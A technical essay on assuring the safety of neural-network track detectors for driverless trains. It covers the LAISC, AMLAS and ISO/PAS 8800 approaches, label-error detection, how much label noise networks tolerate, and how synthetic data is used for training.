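In seven of the ten requirements in the published extract, Schnitzer and colleagues leave a number blank for the user to supply, such as the share of labels to check by hand or the lowest acceptable score. The other three call for evidence of a process or for an approved argument.

Some concerns cannot be measured. For poor model design choices, such as an unsuitable type of network, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requiring developers to justify their choices and at least *n* independent experts to review and approve the reasons. The value of *n* depends on how critical the application is and how much the choices could affect safety.

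Both kinds of requirement give a yes or a no, but they rely on human judgement at different points. In the fog test, people use judgement to choose the images and the threshold. Anyone with the network, those images and the formula can then repeat the test and should get the same score. In the design review, people judge the design itself. An assessor can easily confirm that *n* people signed, but this shows only that they thought the design was good.

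A larger *n* helps only if the experts make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers would overlook a certain flaw one time in five. If their errors are independent, all three will overlook it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they share a blind spot, perhaps because they all trained on the same type of network, the figure stays at 20%. A railway company that uses this kind of requirement should therefore define "independent" to mean more than working in another department.

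The same mixed team that chose the concerns also sets the thresholds. Schnitzer and colleagues say that a threshold should reflect the state of the art, the particular application and, for robustness, how likely and how severe each condition is. These considerations are sensible, but they do not determine a number. The state of the art shows what current networks can do, which may be less than safety requires. Neither LAISC paper connects an IoU threshold to the project's own target, a PFD of 1%.

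Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold for every metric could create a false sense of confidence, because it may be unclear how one component's score affects the safety of the whole train. They ask the team to discuss whether the evidence is adequate and to document the discussion in the assurance case. Zeller and Schnitzer still describe defining verifiable requirements as challenging and dependent on expert judgement. As a safeguard, LAISC has the team fix each threshold beforehand, so that nobody can set it to match the network's score.

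### Two alternatives: AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800

A team can also organise the safety argument around the stages of development, as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* does (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021). Its six stages are setting the scope, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a template for part of the argument with their own claims and evidence.

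The guidance shows how a requirement becomes more precise in stages. A car's safety analysis might produce the requirement that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. The developers turn this into requirements on the model, for instance that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. They then add a performance requirement, such as detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and robustness requirements, such as finding people in any pose and across a defined range of light. The figures are examples, and Hawkins and colleagues do not derive the 0.93 from an acceptable accident rate.

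They do, however, propose a way to check such a figure. Besides having experts review the requirements, developers can simulate a system that meets them and observe what happens in a set of scenarios. For the train, this would mean simulating a detector that only just meets its threshold and counting how often the train stops in time. LAISC would benefit from a step like this, since it would give the expert team a firmer basis for its thresholds than the state of the art.

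Schnitzer and colleagues call AMLAS generic because it does not assume particular capabilities or shortcomings of AI. It still addresses many of the same concerns as LAISC. Every AMLAS argument must address robustness, and the AMLAS data requirements include label accuracy. But AMLAS users have to work out which weaknesses could arise at each stage, while LAISC users start with a list of them. AMLAS also takes the acceptable risk as given, so it cannot be used to settle the disagreement over targets for driverless trains.

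The AMLAS process takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a case study of automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the process. Zeller and Schnitzer observe that the resulting argument is huge even for a very restricted ODD, and that it remains unclear whether the argument is complete and detailed enough.

The car industry's specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards from a system that works as built but not well enough. Its 172 pages cover assurance arguments, the derivation of safety requirements, data sets, testing, safety analysis and monitoring in operation. An annex gives an example of an argument structure, and a short subclause covers metrics and thresholds.

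In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO explains that it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast. It offers principles for an argument that each project has to build for itself, and it leaves hazard and risk analysis to other standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 also presupposes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates and other targets for the AI component. According to the framework, nobody has done this even for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. It has not been done for driverless trains either, as the unexplained origin of the 1% target shows. The specification may change soon, because ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

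A project can use more than one of these. In safe.trAIn, the engineers used LAISC to decide which concerns to address and a development process based partly on AMLAS to decide when to address them. However, none of the three documents provides the threshold.

### If every concern is absent, is the detector safe?

The LAISC argument has two premises. The first is that if the track detector were unsafe for a reason specific to AI, at least one concern on the list would be present. The second is that no concern on the list is present. Together, these entail that the detector is not unsafe for a reason specific to AI, so any doubt about that conclusion has to be about the premises.

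The first premise is true only if the list is complete. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that such lists "do not claim to be complete" and advise users to extend them. Two groups of specialists began with the same nine concerns and added different ones, so another group might well find more.

A reasonable reply is that conventional hazard analysis also starts from lists and experience, and nobody can prove that it has found every hazard. Abrecht and colleagues point out that unknown situations are a problem for every automated driving system, whether or not it uses neural networks, and that ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. But the reply is weaker for driverless trains, because lists of conventional hazards come from long experience with equipment in service, including its accidents, and there is no comparable record for learned obstacle detection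 on main lines.

The second premise depends on the requirements being a good substitute for the concerns. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that information can get lost when a team breaks a broad concern into measurable goals. Suppose the detector passes one test in fog and another with raindrops on the lens. It could still fail when both occur together, which is fairly common. The team would have met both requirements without showing that the detector is robust. Schnitzer and colleagues note that every top-down assurance case faces this problem, and they deliberately give no general rules for the breakdown because it depends too much on the application.

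"Absent" is also too strong a word for some concerns. A large neural network, for example, will always be hard to explain. Zeller and Schnitzer often write instead that a concern is sufficiently mitigated, which is more realistic but weakens the conclusion. If each of the 22 concerns left a 0.1% chance of missing an obstacle, the total could be as high as 2.2%, more than double the project's target, even though each one looked negligible. LAISC has no procedure for adding up the remaining risks, and it could not have one while its metrics measure things as different as image overlap and annotators' knowledge.

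Schnitzer and colleagues intend their method to be one part of a larger assurance case, where it increases confidence by showing that the developers have managed the problems specific to AI. They write that it does not estimate the probability that the system will cause harm or provide a universal guarantee of safety.

That defence is good, provided the other parts exist. European rules require control of systematic faults as well as a tolerable failure rate. LAISC helps with the first directly and with the second indirectly, because several of the concerns, including wrong labels, unrepresentative data and overlap between training and test images, could make a measured rate misleading. A developer who has dealt with them is more credible when reporting 299 successes. There is also no more rigorous method available. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated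 Vehicles*, conclude from their survey that nobody can expect formal proofs of safety for complex AI systems at this stage.

### How confident should an assessor be?

Since the argument cannot be conclusive, an assessor has to judge how strong it is. One way is to look systematically for reasons to doubt it, which specialists call defeaters. Confidence in the argument grows as the team answers them. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types, which can be illustrated with the fog branch. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a trial run in which the detector lost the track in fog. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for example because the fog in the images was artificial. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, since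 a high mIoU does not ensure that the detector marks the distant stretch of track where an obstacle matters.

This approach still has the completeness problem, because a team can answer only the doubts that somebody has raised. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) lists common types of doubt from published safety cases as an initial guide, but leaves tests with users to future work. Teams may also be tempted to raise weak objections just to dismiss them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore proposes recording each doubt's rationale, assumptions and possible impact in writing, so that a reviewer can see why the team dismissed it.

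Other researchers try to express confidence as a number. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide the opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Their example is a detector for traffic cones that found 2,334 cones in a test and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. With *r* successes and *s* failures, the formulas are:

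belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2) = 2,334 / 2,442 ≈ 0.956

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2) = 106 / 2,442 ≈ 0.043

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2) = 2 / 2,442 ≈ 0.001

The tiny uncertainty reflects only the sample size. Herd and Heinemann increase it by hand to allow for doubts about data quality, so the final uncertainty still depends on expert judgement.

The calculation also treats the share of cones found as the degree of belief that the detector performs well enough, but these are different quantities. If safety required a recall of 99%, a detector that just met the requirement would miss about 24 of the 2,440 cones. This detector missed 106, which would be overwhelming evidence that it falls short, yet the formula would still give a belief of 0.956 that it performs well enough.

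The more novel part of the method updates these values in operation. After every ten video frames, a monitor counts the frames in which the detector missed at least half the nearby cones. Any such frame lowers confidence at once, and good frames restore it slowly. This suits a railway, where conditions change over the years. But the trial took place in a simulator, where the position of every cone is known, and a train in service would need another way to detect missed objects.

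Effort is another obstacle. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that applying one of three numerical methods to an argument with about 350 elements would take 13 to 26 hours. They assume five minutes for each judgement about a piece of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how claims combine. If those times are realistic, the effort seems modest for a train.

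One of the three methods addresses the main objection to LAISC. Its users specify a "leakage" for each step, which is the chance that a claim is false even though everything supporting it is true. If a team put the leakage at 10% for the step from "we have dealt with all 22 concerns" to "the detector is safe", it could never be more than 90% confident in the conclusion, however good its test results. The team therefore has to state how complete it thinks its list is. However, Diemert and Weber estimate that this method takes 14 hours by assuming that software fills in the leakage for four out of five steps.

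## How are label errors found, and how much do they matter?

If two annotators are asked to mark the rails in the same photograph, one might mark only the two strips of metal and the other the whole track, including the sleepers. Schnitzer and colleagues use this example to show how an ambiguous instruction can significantly reduce a model's performance. The heads of the two rails are together about 14 centimetres wide and a sleeper is about 2.6 metres long, so in each row of the image the first label covers only about 5% of the second. The two masks would therefore have an IoU of about 0.05, even if both annotators were careful.

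Developers settle such questions in a written labelling guide. The German Centre for Rail Traffic Research published one in October 2023 with the requirements for OSDaR23, according to Freund, Naumann and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations*. Other projects have their own definitions. In *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026), a set of test tasks for railway perception, annotators trace the outer rail head on each side with a polyline, a chain of straight segments. The project reused images from OSDaR23 but kept, extended or replaced their labels according to its own policy. A label can therefore be right under one guide and wrong under another, so nobody can count errors until the developers have written down what they want the network to find.

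### Errors in training and errors in testing

Label errors in the training data affect what the network learns, and those in the test data affect how well its developers think it performs. Both effects depend partly on whether the errors are random or systematic.

If annotators mislabel one in ten pixels at the edge of the track at random, the network can still learn the right answer from enough examples, because nine in ten similar pixels are labelled correctly. But if every annotator leaves out the far end of the track, the network learns to leave it out too, because it has no correct examples to learn from.

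A test set with the same missing labels as the training set can inflate a detector's score. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people search four popular datasets again for every visible object, with at least 11 annotators judging each one. In KITTI, a collection of street scenes for research on self-driving cars, the number of labelled objects rose by 60%, from 39,597 to 63,348. Part of the increase reflects a different labelling convention, because the original annotators had marked some regions as areas to ignore. RT-DETR, a detector trained on the original labels, had an mAP of 78.5 (out of 100) against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. The score of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 with the new labels. Most likely, RT-DETR had learned to miss the kinds of objects that the original labels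 left out.

Wrong test labels often matter little to researchers who are comparing models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong on average across ten well-known datasets, but correcting them did not change the ranking of the models. Penquitt and colleagues also found largely stable rankings. Stable rankings do little to reassure an assessor, because a train's safety depends on how often its detector fails, not on how that detector compares with others.

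In all four datasets the most common error was a missing object, and wrong classes were rare. Many of the missing objects were small. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the new annotation revealed 16,219 missing objects, but only 2,685 of them were at least 40 pixels high and clear enough for strong agreement among the annotators. Many small objects are too far away to matter to a car, but they often matter to a train, which needs roughly 560 metres to stop from 120 km/h. A person who is 40 pixels tall in the image at 100 metres is about 7 pixels tall at that distance.

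### What LAISC requires of the labels

Schnitzer and colleagues break the concern about inaccurate labels into three goals with five verifiable requirements:

| Goal | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G1.1: a process that produces accurate labels | VR1.1.1: the process follows quality guidelines | Documented guidelines and process |
| | VR1.1.2: annotators know the guideline | Results of a knowledge test |
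| G1.2: measured accuracy and effect on the model | VR1.2.1: a person reviews more than *x*% of the labels | Review report |
| | VR1.2.2: wrong labels change the model's performance by no more than a set amount | Sensitivity analysis |
| G1.3: automatic detection of wrong labels | VR1.3: developers remove or correct images with a low label-quality score | Scores from confident learning |

For the first goal, they also recommend separating the roles of annotator and independent reviewer, and suggest starting from the labelling procedures of well-known datasets such as COCO. But even a respected and well-documented process like COCO's can leave out many objects. In a random sample of 600 COCO images, experts working with Penquitt and colleagues found that the original labels missed about 13% of the visible objects.

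Testing whether annotators know the guideline has a similar weakness, because it doesn't check whether the guideline is good. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) identified 18 recurring types of error in the supply chain for automated cars, including ambiguous instructions, insufficient guidance and annotators who do not know what the labels are for. An annotator could score full marks on the test and still be affected by all three. It would help to give several annotators the same difficult images and see where their masks differ.

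The review requirement sets a minimum share of labels to review but no maximum error rate. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, a report proving that people have revised *x*% of the data is sufficient, so the developers would meet the requirement even if the reviewers found errors throughout. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of labels checked rather than the percentage. If reviewers check 10% of 1,000 labels at random and find no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 3% (at 95% confidence). If they check 1% of 300,000 labels in the same way and find none, the rate is at most about 0.1%. A better requirement would set an upper limit on the error rate and a confidence level. It would also have reviewers search the whole image, since checking existing labels cannot reveal missing ones.

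### Confident learning

Having people recheck every training label is not feasible for any project, so the third goal is to develop software that points them to the suspicious ones. The proposed method is confident learning, which was developed in *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) to estimate how many labels of each class are wrong and which ones they are. It looks for labels that conflict with a trained network's high-confidence predictions. The method is applied to the pixels of the track detector's images as follows.

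1. The developers split the labelled images into, say, five parts, train a network on four of them and have it predict the fifth. They repeat this until they have a prediction for every image from a network that did not train on it. Each pixel now has a label and a predicted probability of being track.
2. They calculate a threshold for each class, which is the average probability that the network assigns to the class over all pixels with that label. Suppose this is 0.80 for track and 0.90 for not track.
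3. They compare each pixel with the thresholds. A pixel labelled "not track" with a probability of 0.85 for track exceeds the track threshold, so they count it as probably mislabelled. A pixel with 0.60 for track and 0.40 for not track reaches neither threshold, and they leave it out of the count.
4. They enter the counts in a table of observed labels against estimated true labels, and scale up each row to the number of pixels with that label.

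For 1,000 pixels, the result might look like this, with the scaled numbers in brackets:

| Observed label | Estimated true label: track | Estimated true label: not track | Pixels with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track | 152 (190) | 8 (10) | 200 |
| Not track | 35 (40) | 665 (760) | 800 |

An estimated 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. In 40 of these cases the annotators left out track, and in 10 they marked something else as track, which suggests that they tend to draw the track too small. Each class has its own threshold because a network may be generally more confident about one class than another. A single threshold would produce too many suspected errors for one class and too few for the other.

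Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning finds label errors exactly under certain conditions. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular image. This is reasonable for photographs of animals, where a leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub". It does not fit railway images well, because annotators are much more likely to mislabel track that is distant or in shadow than track directly in front of the train. The method also needs a network whose predictions differ from the wrong labels. If all the annotators stop drawing at the same distance, a network trained on their work will confidently predict the same labels, and the software will flag nothing. Confident learning is therefore weakest against systematic errors, which Schnitzer and colleagues most want to eliminate.

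The requirement in LAISC applies to whole images, so the developers have to combine the pixel results into one score. Lad and Mueller (2023), in *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model*, compared seven ways of doing this. One is to calculate the share of an image's pixels that confident learning accepts, which hardly changes if the error is small. The score they found particularly effective, called softmin, gives far more weight to the pixels where the network gives the annotated class the lowest probability. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and the network gives the annotated class a probability of 0.95 at all but ten of them, where it gives 0.05. The plain average falls only from 0.95 to 0.949, but softmin (with Lad and Mueller's setting) falls to 0.15. This sensitivity to small errors suits a railway, where the label error that matters may cover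 only a few pixels of distant track. However, they tested the scores on simulated street scenes to which they had added random label errors.

Real errors are harder to find. Penquitt and colleagues tested three error-detection tools, including ObjectLab, from the company behind the confident learning software, on the errors that their re-annotation had revealed. All three did worse than a simple method that lists the boxes a good detector draws where there is no label, ranked by the detector's confidence. At its best setting, this method still found only 62% of the errors in KITTI and 44% in Cityscapes, another set of street scenes. In Cityscapes, 72% of its warnings were false.

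Suspected errors must also be confirmed and corrected, which can introduce new ones. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of confirming suspected errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels. When 11 people answered a single quick question about each box, their answers introduced several hundred new errors, and the cheapest strategies added more errors than they removed. LAISC allows a single annotator to revise a flagged image, or the image can be excluded. Exclusion carries another risk, because a network's predictions are uncertain for images with wrong labels but also for difficult images, such as those taken in fog. Developers who discard every image with a low score could remove the hardest cases from the test set and make the detector look better than it is.

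### Nine rules for railway labels

Software can find some errors without a neural network, because railway tracks have a regular structure. Freund and colleagues at DB InfraGO, the German railway infrastructure company, wrote nine rules for common labelling errors and applied them to the final release of OSDaR23. This is a demanding test, because the rules could find only errors that people had missed when checking the dataset by hand.

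| The rule flags | Only for railways? | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A track that continues above the horizon | Yes | 96–97% |
| No label for the track the train is on | Yes | 100% |
| More than one left or right rail on a track | Yes | 100% |
| Left and right rails swapped | Yes | 100% |
| A connecting track that starts and ends on the same track | Yes | 100% |
| An object of impossible size, such as a person over 3 metres tall | No | 96–97% |
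| A property that changes between images or sensors, such as the type of a mast | No | 96–97% |
| A missing property, such as a track without an identification number | No | 100% |
| A property that does not belong, such as a species for a person | No | 100% |

The dataset contains 204,091 annotations, or 1,651,208 elements when their properties are also counted. The rules flagged 35,931 of these elements (2.18%), and people then checked every flag. All the flags from six of the rules were real errors, while 3% to 4% of those from each of the other three were false alarms. One false alarm was a construction vehicle that exceeded the size limit because its excavator arm was fully extended. Others arose because the horizon rule assumes flat ground, or because the labelling requirements did not cover an unusual case. DB InfraGO has released the software, so other developers can run the same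 checks.

Freund and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of all errors that the rules found. That would have required a complete list of the errors in at least part of the dataset. The 2.18% figure covers only nine kinds of error.

The software cannot detect the most dangerous kind of label error, a person whom nobody labelled, because it reads only the annotation files and never opens the images or lidar scans. It can tell that a labelled person is too tall, but it has no data on an unlabelled one. It can detect a missing label for the train's own track because the train must always be on one, but it cannot assume in the same way that a person is present.

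To find unlabelled people, software has to analyse the sensor data. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a program developed for self-driving cars that compares human labels with a detector's predictions over time. If the detector follows something of plausible size and speed through several frames and no annotator has labelled it, Fixy puts it near the top of a list for experts to check. In a 15-second scene that the researchers had audited thoroughly, Fixy found 18 of the 24 objects that annotators had missed. It also found a motorcycle, visible for less than a second, that an internal audit had missed. The recall of 75% comes from a single scene, and Fixy cannot find an object that both the annotators and the detector missed. OSDaR23 consists of sequences, so developers could try the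 same approach on it alongside the nine rules.

### Labels drawn by a network

Drawing tracks by hand is slow. *ARIDA* (Dornik, Sieberichs and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains a network on a few manually labelled images and uses it to label the rest. The network marks each track as an area, and the software turns the area into two polylines, one for each side. If the result passes a quality gate, the software accepts it without human review. It sends some of the remaining images to an annotator, starting with those whose predictions are least certain, and retrains the network with the new labels.

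On RailSem19, a collection of varied railway images, ARIDA started with 100 manual labels, requested 228 more and labelled 772 images itself. This is a 67% saving in manual labels, measured against a pool of 1,000 images. On OSDaR23, where successive images are very similar, it started with 20 labels, requested 52 more and saved 93%. A computer program supplied existing labels in place of a human annotator, so the figures count requests, not working hours. They also come from one random selection of images.

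For an assurance case, the quality gate matters more than the savings. It has three conditions:

- The network's confidence that the object is a track is at least 0.99.
- The network's own estimate of the IoU of its mask is at least 0.90.
- A contour score is at least 0.70.

The first two tests rely on the network's own estimates of how good its output is. The third compares the outline of the network's mask with the outline rebuilt from the polylines, so it checks the conversion but not whether the mask was right. If the network marks a farm track as a railway with high confidence and the software converts the mask accurately, the wrong label passes all three tests.

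The contour score is also lenient about gaps. It combines precision *P*, the share of the rebuilt outline that matches the mask, with recall *R*, the share of the mask's outline that survives the conversion:

score = 1.5625 × *P* × *R* / (0.5625 × *P* + *R*)

If the polylines contain no errors but cover only half the outline, then *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.5, and the score is 0.74, which is enough. Dornik and colleagues chose this weighting because they considered wrongly placed rails worse than missing ones. For obstacle detection, missing rails may be worse, since a train's perception system cannot determine whether an object is on a stretch of track that it has not recognised.

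Correct labels were available for the automatically labelled images, so the wrong labels among those accepted could have been counted, but the paper does not report this number. ARIDA is a promising way to produce training data quickly, but until somebody measures how many of its accepted labels are wrong, people should label the test data. Otherwise a network would be tested against labels it had helped to produce.

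### How much label noise can a network tolerate?

If networks can cope with a few wrong labels, developers do not need to find them all. The sensitivity analysis in VR1.2.2 is meant to test whether networks can. The developers take a set of accurately labelled images and corrupt some of the labels in a copy, for example by shifting the edges of the track. They train the same type of network on each version and test both networks on separate, accurately labelled images. If the network trained on accurate labels reaches an mIoU of 0.80, the other reaches 0.78, and the largest allowed difference is 0.03, the developers have met the requirement.

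This experiment is sound and isolates the effect of the labels because everything else is the same. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the result is limited to the two test networks. It applies to the network on the train only if the developers trained that network in the same way. Training also has a random element, so the developers should repeat the comparison several times to avoid mistaking chance for an effect of the labels.

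A more serious problem is that the developers choose the errors, and a network that tolerates these may not tolerate the ones their annotators make. *Staged Voxel-Level Deep Reinforcement Learning for 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) describes the usual artificial errors, which flip labels to another class at random or by fixed rules, as often inadequate for this kind of task because they do not reflect real mistakes. It instead uses masks that are slightly too large or too small, and labels from a network adapted to new data, which tend to contain systematic errors. The track detector's developers should first study the errors that reviewers find and then imitate them.

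The average mIoU can also hide the effect of label errors on distant track. On straight, level track, the share of track pixels beyond a given distance is inversely proportional to the square of that distance. If the track first comes into view 10 metres ahead of the camera, only 1% of its pixels show track more than 100 metres away. Suppose the corrupted labels omit all of this distant track and the network learns to do the same. Its IoU could still be 0.99, and it would pass the sensitivity test even though it detected no track far enough ahead for a fast train to stop. The developers should therefore calculate the score separately for different distances.

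Schnitzer and colleagues base their approach on the view that networks can learn well despite random label errors, but that systematic errors are a serious problem. They cite papers from 2018 to 2022 in support and acknowledge that the exact effect of wrong labels is an open question. More recent experiments support the distinction between random and systematic errors, but not the idea that networks generally tolerate label noise.

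*Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) tests the effect of label errors on ultrasound images of the heart, using incomplete masks, distorted boundaries and merged areas. Performance declined gradually and stayed fairly good with random errors, but declined more with systematic ones. Distorted boundaries and merged areas produced more very poor results. In *Exploring Single Domain Generalization of LiDAR-based Semantic Segmentation under Imperfect Labels* (2025), which concerns road scenes, label noise of 2% to 5% had only a marginal effect. At 10% noise, however, the mIoU fell from 58% to 33%, and at 50% it was 11%.

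The closest railway evidence concerns systematic errors. In *Railway LiDAR semantic segmentation based on intelligent semi-automated data annotation*, Wulff, Schäufele and colleagues (2024) used a camera network to label images from a German line, then transferred the labels to lidar points. Because the two sensors were not perfectly aligned, thin objects in the foreground often received the label of whatever was behind them. A network trained on 602 of these scans recognised people with an IoU of 8%. After further training on 52 scans that people had corrected, its IoU rose to 80% for people but fell from 60% to 51% for rails. The comparison does not isolate the effect of label errors, because the second network had more training, on fewer scans, and the test set had only 25 scans. But the improvement for people is so large that wrong labels are the most plausible cause of the first network's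 poor result. A project that had checked only the results for rails would have missed the problem.

Nobody has published such an experiment for a railway track detector that uses camera images. The 2.18% error rate in OSDaR23 is in the range where noise hardly mattered for road lidar, but this is weak reassurance because the rate is an average over the whole dataset, and the errors could be concentrated in one kind of object or at one distance.

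### What wrong test labels do to a failure rate

A network may learn to ignore a few wrong labels in training, but any wrong label in the test set can hide a failure. If an annotator overlooks a person standing on the track and the detector misses them too, the test records a correct result. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) show how to allow for such errors. They define the label-fault rate as the probability that a randomly chosen test item's label differs from the one it should have for the component's purpose.

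Every real failure is either recorded as a failure or not. The recorded ones are at most as frequent as the measured failure rate. An unrecorded one is possible only if the label is wrong, so these are at most as frequent as wrong labels. Therefore:

true failure rate ≤ measured failure rate + label-fault rate

If the measured failure rate is 0.5% and the label-fault rate is 1%, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.5%. In that worst case, 10,000 encounters would include 50 recorded failures and 100 wrong labels that each hide another failure. The measured rate is half of safe.trAIn's 1% target, but the developers can no longer claim that the detector meets the target.

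This correction can make tests much more demanding. In an example by Kläs and colleagues, a car must recognise stop signs with a failure rate below 0.2%, at a confidence level of 99.99%. In a test with 100,000 images, it must miss fewer than 149 signs if all the labels are right, but fewer than 64 if the label-fault rate is 0.1%. For the train, supporting a target failure rate of 1% takes 299 encounters without a failure if all the labels are right. It takes 373 if the label-fault rate is 0.2% and 598 if it is 0.5%, and no number is enough if it is 1%.

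The bound assumes the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a detector failure. If label errors and detector failures were independent and each occurred in 1% of encounters, only one encounter in 10,000 would have both, and the correction would be tiny. Kläs and colleagues reject independence because cases that are hard for annotators are usually hard for the network too. A person in dark clothing at the edge of a wood is one example. The true value probably lies between these extremes, but without evidence about how often the errors coincide, an assessor should insist on the worst case.

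The 2.18% from OSDaR23 is a share of annotation elements, whereas the formula needs the label-fault rate as a share of encounters with obstacles. Using the 2.18% anyway would put the bound above 1% even for a detector with no recorded failures. The figure includes many flagged elements, such as a missing identification number, that could not hide a failure, which makes it too high for this purpose, but it also leaves out every person whom nobody labelled, which makes it too low. One mistake can also recur in many frames of a sequence, so even a correct count of wrong elements would not show how many encounters they affect.

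Setting a suitable error rate requires defining a wrong label, and the definition makes a large difference. Penquitt and colleagues (2025) found that 18% to 49% of pedestrians in KITTI had a missing or badly placed box, depending on how small and how ambiguous a pedestrian could be and still count. The problem is worse for track masks because mask errors lie on a spectrum, as *Data-Centric Benchmark for Label Noise Estimation and Ranking in Remote Sensing* (2026) points out. Almost every mask is wrong by a few pixels. For the train, a workable definition might be that a mask is wrong if it omits any stretch of track where an obstacle would require braking.

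Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating the label error rate from the agreement between several annotators or from repeated measurements. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.2%, reviewers would have to check 1,497 randomly chosen labels and find no errors. The test result has its own uncertainty, so if it and the label error rate are each stated with 95% confidence, the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be 90%. Agreement between annotators also does not reveal mistakes they all make because of the same guideline.

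For a test set of a few hundred encounters, the better solution is to check every label thoroughly. The most careful procedure in the 2025 KITTI study collected an average of 48 answers per box, which took about 125 seconds of annotators' time. At one box per encounter, 299 encounters would take a little over ten hours. Even at twenty boxes per encounter, the work would take one person about five weeks, which is a small expense compared with recording the encounters.

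## How well do models trained on synthetic data work on real railways?

Recording a few hundred encounters is much harder than labelling them, so developers make some of the data artificially. When real training data are scarce, adding synthetic data usually improves a network's performance on real railway recordings. However, synthetic data have not replaced real data. In one lidar study, a detector trained on simulation alone found almost nothing.

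### Four ways to make railway data

The most thorough method is to build the whole scene in a game engine, the software used to make video games. In *SynDRA*, D'Amico, Nesti and colleagues (2025) used maps and height data to recreate four areas, each 4 by 4 kilometres, and drove a virtual train with two cameras through them. They can change the weather or the time of day, and the engine labels every pixel automatically because each object has its own code. But everything in the image is artificial, and the scene contains only what somebody has modelled.

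A quicker method is to cut an obstacle out of one photograph and paste it into a photograph of a railway. Datasets such as *SynRailObs* (2025) combine backgrounds and obstacles from different sources. The background can be real, but Nesti, D'Amico and colleagues (2026) object in *OSDaR-AR* that pasted obstacles do not have a realistic size or appearance. The method also works only for single images and cannot produce reliable lidar data.

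Generative models, which learn from large image collections to produce new pictures, offer more variety for little effort. They usually don't work from a three-dimensional scene, so their pictures may not make physical sense. *RailSyn* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined an existing pool of generated railway images. Some had backgrounds that hardly resembled a railway, some had obstacles in implausible positions relative to the track, and others had obstacles with unnaturally sharp outlines.

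Augmented reality adds a computer-drawn obstacle to a real recording. Software estimates where the camera was in each frame and draws the obstacle from the same viewpoint, so that it has the right size and stays in place as the train moves. If the estimate is wrong, the obstacle drifts. The obstacle also looks somewhat computer-made.

### Where synthetic and real data differ

The reality gap has several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. The most obvious cause is that the colours, textures and light in simulated images look slightly wrong. Better graphics can reduce this difference, and so can a network that makes simulated images look more like photographs.

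Simulated sensors also behave differently from real ones. The simulated lidar data in *Towards Railway Domain Adaptation for LiDAR-based 3D Detection* (Diaz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2025) contain no noise and lack the intensity values that a real lidar records, which show how strongly a surface reflected the beam.

Simulated scenes can differ from real ones in content, which more realistic graphics would not fix. Diaz and colleagues found that lidar points on pedestrians were on average 111 metres away in their simulation and 50 metres away in OSDaR23. This was because the simulated scenes were mostly open country, while many of the real ones were stations or had dense vegetation.

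The least obvious difference between synthetic and real data is in the labels. A simulator can mark each patch of sky between the branches of a tree and separate the ballast inside the rails from the ballast outside, which is finer than any annotator would draw by hand. D'Amico and colleagues warn that such detail may exceed what a network can distinguish and so reduce its accuracy. It can also lower the score of a correct prediction. Suppose an annotator outlines a tree with 1,000 pixels, of which 150 are really sky. A network that correctly labels only the other 850 as tree gets an IoU of just 0.85 against the human label. Fine simulator labels are therefore an advantage only if the real test labels follow the same rules.

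Simulated lidar data has a similar problem. The simulator used by Diaz and colleagues draws a box around every relevant object, even if the laser never hit it. For training, they kept only objects with at least five lidar points, to match what an annotator could have seen.

### Simulated images and the track detector

D'Amico and colleagues ran two experiments with networks pretrained on Cityscapes street scenes. In both, they added simulated images to real training images from RailSem19 and tested the networks only on real images.

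| | Whole scene | The train's own track |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assign each pixel to a class, such as sky, vegetation or railway | Mark the area between the rails the train is on |
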